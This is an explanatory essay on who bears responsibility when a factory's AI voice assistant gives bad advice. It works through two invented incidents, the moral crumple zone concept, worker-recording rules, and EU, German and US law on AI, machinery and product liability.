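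Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from a German textile employers' association, concludes that introducing AI at work regularly requires the works council's agreement. It mentions an exception that a Hamburg court made for employees who used ChatGPT through private accounts, but an assistant that runs on company headsets and keeps recordings is very different. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also applies, and its principles include collecting no more personal data than necessary, using it only for the stated purpose and telling people about it. According to a guide from the British security authority NPSA, German criminal law also protects the privacy of the spoken word, which is a strong reason not to record bystanders secretly.

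Employers have complaints about the German system. Luther accuses some works councils of obstruction for its own sake and calls the case law overly rigid. Negotiation can delay a useful tool, but it also gives operators a reason to believe the promises about their recordings, which a manager's email may not. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026) provides an annotated model agreement on AI that the two sides can use as a starting point.

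Employers in Liechtenstein may not use systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour, according to the Liechtenstein National Administration's *Monitoring of the employees*. If they need a monitoring system for other reasons, they must design it so that it doesn't impair employees' health or freedom of movement. Recordings kept only to correct the assistant would presumably fall under this second rule. A weekly ranking of operators by how many questions they asked would be very hard to defend under the ban on monitoring behaviour.

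A workable agreement might have the assistant listen only while the operator holds down a button, and delete each recording after two weeks unless someone has reported a problem or picked it for a random check. Two weeks is long enough to investigate a batch that the laboratory rejects the next day, but not a customer's complaint months later. For such complaints, the plant could keep the text of the question and answer with the batch record. EBuddy avoids much of the problem by processing speech on the operator's device and passing on only text, but without the recording, nobody can later prove a speech-recognition error.

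Removing names from the records doesn't always protect operators, because if only one runs the line at night, the shift roster identifies the speaker. The agreement therefore has to limit how people use the recordings as well as what the recordings contain. It could name the two or three people who may listen, including a works-council member, and forbid any use in appraisals or discipline. Managers would lose some information about who needs training, but they could ask the operators instead.

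## Who answers for a mistake

A complete recording of a bad answer still leaves open who is responsible for the damage. People use the word "responsible" for several different things:

- Causing a mistake means doing something, or failing to do it, without which the mistake wouldn't have happened.
- Being to blame means having acted worse than others could reasonably expect, given what one knew and could do.
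- Having to explain a mistake means owing others an account of what happened and why.
- Being disciplined means that the employer imposes a penalty, such as a warning or dismissal.
- Being legally liable means that the law requires one to pay compensation or a fine.

Being accountable for a mistake means having to explain it and bear the consequences, such as legal liability. An employer can be liable even when no manager is to blame, and an operator can cause a mistake, explain it fully and deserve no penalty.

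### A spoilt batch and a crushed hand

In the first of two invented incidents on the filling line, a novice is alone with the foaming filler at one in the morning. The assistant transcribes the novice's question correctly but advises raising the speed from 100 to 110 canisters a minute, based on an instruction for the old nozzles, which mechanics replaced in March. The foam gets worse and leaves detergent on the threads of the canisters, so the caps don't seal. The line fills 19,800 canisters in three hours, and the laboratory rejects them all the next day. The plant loses €2 on each canister, or €39,600 in total.

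A month later, an experienced operator asks how to clear a blocked nozzle. The assistant reads out a real cleaning step but omits the step before it, which is to isolate the filler from its energy sources. The filler is only paused. Somebody has taped down the guard switch, so the machine can restart with the guard open, and the nozzles come down on the operator's hand.

| | What they knew and could have changed: batch | What they knew and could have changed: injury |
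|---|---|---|
| Operator | Saw the foam getting worse and could have slowed down, but didn't know that speed causes foam | Had training in isolation and could have locked out the filler, but didn't know about the tape |
| Supervisor | Had told the shift to "ask the assistant first", and could have given them someone to phone | Had seen the tape a week earlier and could have stopped the line |
| Document owner | Knew about the new nozzles and could have withdrawn the old instruction | Could have repeated the isolation warning in the cleaning step |
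| Employer | Knew that nobody had tested the assistant on outdated instructions, and could have delayed its release | Could have blocked questions about reaching in, and inspected the guards |
| System integrator (the firm that built and installed the assistant) | Knew that it searched superseded pages, and could have excluded them | Knew that the software cut manuals into short passages, and could have kept warnings attached to steps |
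| Model supplier | Knew that models tend to follow outdated documents, but nothing about these nozzles | Knew that models can omit steps, but nothing about this filler |

The novice caused the loss of the batch most directly but knew the least. The people who knew more had made their mistakes weeks earlier, when they had time to think. In the second incident, the supervisor seems most at fault, because dealing with the tape required no knowledge of AI.

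If the supervisor and the integrator could each have prevented the injury, both can be fully to blame for their own failure. Shares of compensation, however, have to add up to 100%, which is one reason lawyers and colleagues may reach different answers about the same accident.

### "The assistant only advises"

A manager might argue that the operator is responsible for both incidents, because the assistant only gives advice and the operator made the decision. This argument assumes that the operator was free to refuse, could reasonably have known better, and wasn't expected to follow the advice.

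The novice was free to refuse in the sense that the assistant couldn't change the speed itself. But the supervisor had told the shift to ask the assistant first, and there was nobody else to ask. The novice also couldn't easily have known better, because the advice came from a genuine company instruction and nothing on the screen mentioned the new nozzles. The assumptions that a worker was free to refuse and could have known better fit the injured operator more closely, since that operator had been trained to isolate the machine and could have stopped to lock it out.

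A plant installs an assistant so that operators can act on its answers without calling an engineer, so the claim that nobody expected them to follow its advice is the hardest to believe. A manager who counts 20 minutes saved per stoppage in the business case can't then say, after a mistake, that operators should have checked everything with someone else. In the Delft trials, Kernan Freire and colleagues left action largely to the operator, but that division of work doesn't settle who is to blame.

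Even if all three assumptions hold and the operator is responsible, others may be responsible too. The document owner still failed to withdraw the old instruction.

Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and saw no reason why the customer should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. This is probably the best-known ruling on a chatbot's bad advice, but it decided a customer's small claim and sets no rule for European employers.

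### The case for holding the person who acts responsible

The operator is at the machine, can see the foam and is the last person who can prevent the damage. Someone who expects to answer for the result also has a reason to check again. If six parties share responsibility, each can blame the other five. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, notes that Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands". Software can't take the blame in any useful sense, so Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable.

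Responsibility can also protect an operator's authority. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give that pilot the final say over its operation. Operators who are proud of their own methods might well prefer to keep both the decision and the responsibility for it. But the aviation rule grants authority along with responsibility, and an operator who can't withdraw a document or summon an engineer has the responsibility without the matching authority.

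### The moral crumple zone

Elish describes a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but this one protects the technology.

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. A junior pilot then raised the nose, and the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Lowering the nose was the right way to recover, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports nevertheless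 concentrated on the pilots.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. They had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, and the tank they used to infer it stayed full throughout. Many early headlines blamed human error, although managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters where the accident began.

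Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case, the manufacturer got the blame. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had worked for months before the accidents became widely known. This suggests that a plant should be slow to assign blame, since the operator's action is usually the first fact anyone establishes.

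The way regulators certify autopilots adds to the problem. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover fails, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot. A supplier's contract could put an operator in the same position by requiring someone to verify every answer, because any accident would then count as a failure to verify.

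Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. A few famous accidents can't show how often people blame the wrong person, and the people in them did make serious mistakes. Both points also apply to the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, the Volvo's own safety features were off while Uber's system drove, and the safety driver had been looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver, who deserved some of the blame, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was the only one to receive criminal punishment.

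A spoilt batch won't make the news, so the account that matters is the factory's incident report, and the manager who chose the assistant may write it.

### When the operator ignores good advice

Now suppose the assistant is right. It tells an experienced operator to stop the filler because a worn seal is letting in air. The operator is sure that the speed is to blame, slows the line slightly instead of stopping the filler, and spoils the batch.

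If whoever acts is responsible, then this operator is. The operator is hard to defend as a moral crumple zone, because they had control and the right information. However, they didn't know the information was right. Doubting the assistant was sensible if it had wrongly blamed the seal in six of its last ten diagnoses. The decision is much harder to excuse if the assistant had a good record and checking the seal took one minute.

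The novice should also be judged by what a person in that position could reasonably have done with what they knew. Judging by the outcome would punish one operator for believing the assistant and the other for doubting it, although neither could tell at the time whether its advice was right. If operators are disciplined for wrongly rejecting advice but not for wrongly accepting it, they will learn to accept everything and will no longer be free to refuse.

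### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules for workplaces apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and a factory assistant could fall into that class in two ways.

One route is through product safety. The assistant would have to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, such as a machine, and that product would have to require an outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes from safety components any system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker intended.

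How this applies to spoken advice is a matter of interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat incorrect outputs as a possible malfunction, and cover software sold separately as an add-on or remote service. Purely financial loss doesn't count as endangerment. An assistant that explains error codes therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk classification. One that tells people how to clear a nozzle comes closer to it, but probably still falls outside, because an ordinary detergent filler isn't on the Machinery Regulation's list of products that need special assessment. That list does include certain safety components that use machine learning, so an AI system that decides whether the filler may restart could well be high-risk.

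The guidelines don't bind courts, and they predate the July amendment. A supplier can't avoid the high-risk classification simply by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the system may still be high-risk if the marketing encourages those uses.

The other way is through employment. Systems intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks by personal traits, are high-risk, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains. An assistant could become such a system if the plant started ranking operators by the questions they asked it. Having a manager make the final decision wouldn't by itself change the classification, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

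Under Article 26, employers using high-risk systems of this second kind will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They will also have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system. The July amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

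Every employer that uses AI at work already has a milder duty to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, taking into account their training and the setting. It doesn't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amended AI Act, including the revised literacy duty |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws on product liability |
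| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for employment systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, and AI requirements for machinery |

### Machinery rules

The Machinery Regulation covers the safety of the filler itself, including its guards and controls. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the compliance firm IBF Solutions, and replaces a directive from 2006. If the plant connects the assistant to the controls and creates a new hazard that requires new protective measures, the plant may take on a manufacturer's legal duties.

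The July amendment also moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the resulting gap in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, and argue that those who design, make and deploy the technology should be accountable. Eurogip, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says the stated aim is to reorganise obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

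The provisions to be carried over include logging and incident reporting by makers, but not Article 26. The employer's duties for AI safety components in machines will therefore come mainly from workplace safety law.

### Who compensates for the injury and the batch

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and explicitly includes software. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for putting the directive into national law. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so an assistant that reached the market earlier generally stays under the old rules.

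The injured operator can claim under the new directive, but the plant can't claim for its batch. The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The plant has to rely on its contract with the integrator or on other national law to recover the €39,600.

The operator could claim against the maker of the assistant and, if a defective model made the assistant defective, against the model supplier too. If a maker is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is also liable. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a plant that built its own assistant could count as one.

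It is less certain that bad advice makes an assistant defective. The directive's preamble says that information isn't a product. In *Krone-Verlag*, a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An assistant that accurately reads out the plant's outdated instruction seems similar to the newspaper, but one that omits a safety warning because its software split the manual in the wrong place seems more like faulty software.

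Under the directive, the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

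Compensation may fall if the operator was at fault, for instance by ignoring isolation training, but not merely because someone else taped down the guard switch.

### Employers and employees in Germany

EU Directive 89/391 requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to the work. Employers must assess risks and train workers when they introduce new technology. Workers must use equipment correctly and leave safety devices alone, but these duties don't remove the employer's responsibility. An employer therefore can't meet its duty by telling operators to verify the assistant's answers.

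In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays for the operator's treatment and, if necessary, a pension. In return, the injured employee generally can't sue the employer or a colleague unless they caused the injury intentionally. The insurer can recover its costs from someone who acted with gross negligence, which could include the supervisor who ignored the tape. It is unclear how the limit on suing the employer applies when the plant is also the manufacturer of the assistant, since the product liability directive doesn't allow national law to exclude a manufacturer's liability.

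For damage to the employer's property, German labour courts limit what an employee owes:

- For slight negligence, the employee pays nothing.
- For ordinary negligence, employer and employee share the loss according to the circumstances.
- For gross negligence, the employee usually pays everything, though courts may reduce the sum if it is far out of proportion to the employee's pay.
- For intentional damage, the employee pays everything.

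The employer has to prove the fault. If the novice earns €3,000 a month, the spoilt batch is worth about 13 months' gross pay. Following a company instruction that the company's own assistant read out looks like slight negligence at most, although no fixed rule classifies it that way. A court would also consider the employer's part in the loss, including its failure to withdraw the instruction. The scale is settled law, but applying it to AI advice is a matter of interpretation.

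### The United States

American workers' compensation, like the German system, pays for most workplace injuries without proof of fault and usually prevents the employee from suing the employer, though the details vary by state. The employee can still sue an outside supplier under state product liability law, but courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app's design to proceed, but that was an early ruling about a consumer product.

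US federal safety law puts the main duties on employers, including a programme for isolating machines from their energy sources during servicing. The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk rules. An American operator may also have less protection from discipline, because most states let employers dismiss workers without showing misconduct.

### Records that show more than the last click

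Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. The driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. An operator who follows an assistant's bad advice could be in the same position, because the integrator may hold the retrieved passages, the model supplier may hold the version history, and the plant may have only a log entry showing that someone raised the speed.

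Besides the recorded question and answer, an investigator needs the exact text that went into the model, the model version and the state of the machine. Asking the same question again isn't enough, because the model may answer differently. The headset's and filler's clocks also have to agree. If they are two minutes apart, nobody can tell whether the operator changed the speed before or after hearing the advice.

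Technical logs alone will still make the operator look responsible, because they capture the button press but not the decisions behind it. The investigator should also collect:

- the history of the instruction, including who approved it and who knew about the new nozzles
- the test results and earlier complaints that managers had received
- the operator's training record and permissions, and what the screen showed
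- the supervisor's messages about targets and about using the assistant
- the staffing that night, and whether anyone was available to help.

An injured person has three years to begin a product liability claim, from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A plant that normally deletes recordings after two weeks therefore has to preserve the relevant ones as soon as someone is hurt. The operator, or a representative, should be able to review these recordings before giving an account of what happened.

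### Settling duties in advance

Contracts can determine which company finally pays, but a supplier can't use one to exclude its product liability towards an injured person. For the lost batch, who pays may depend almost entirely on the contract terms. If the integrator has capped its liability at its yearly fee of €24,000, the plant bears the remaining €15,600 of the loss even when the integrator was entirely at fault.

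The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers about information, technical access and other help. A plant could sensibly ask for the same kind of agreement for an assistant that isn't high-risk. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of model changes and provide access to records after an incident.

Inside the plant, each duty should go to someone who can carry it out. For example, the plant could require the process engineer to withdraw an outdated instruction within one working day of a machine change, and the supervisor to stop the line on finding a bypassed safety guard. Operators should not be required to verify every answer if they have no second source to check against and no time to do it.

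An operator who follows the assistant's advice within approved limits, or rejects it for an honest reason, shouldn't be penalized just because the result was bad. The plant can still discipline someone who knowingly bypasses a guard or lies about what happened. These rules are best agreed on before the first accident, while nobody knows whom they will protect.
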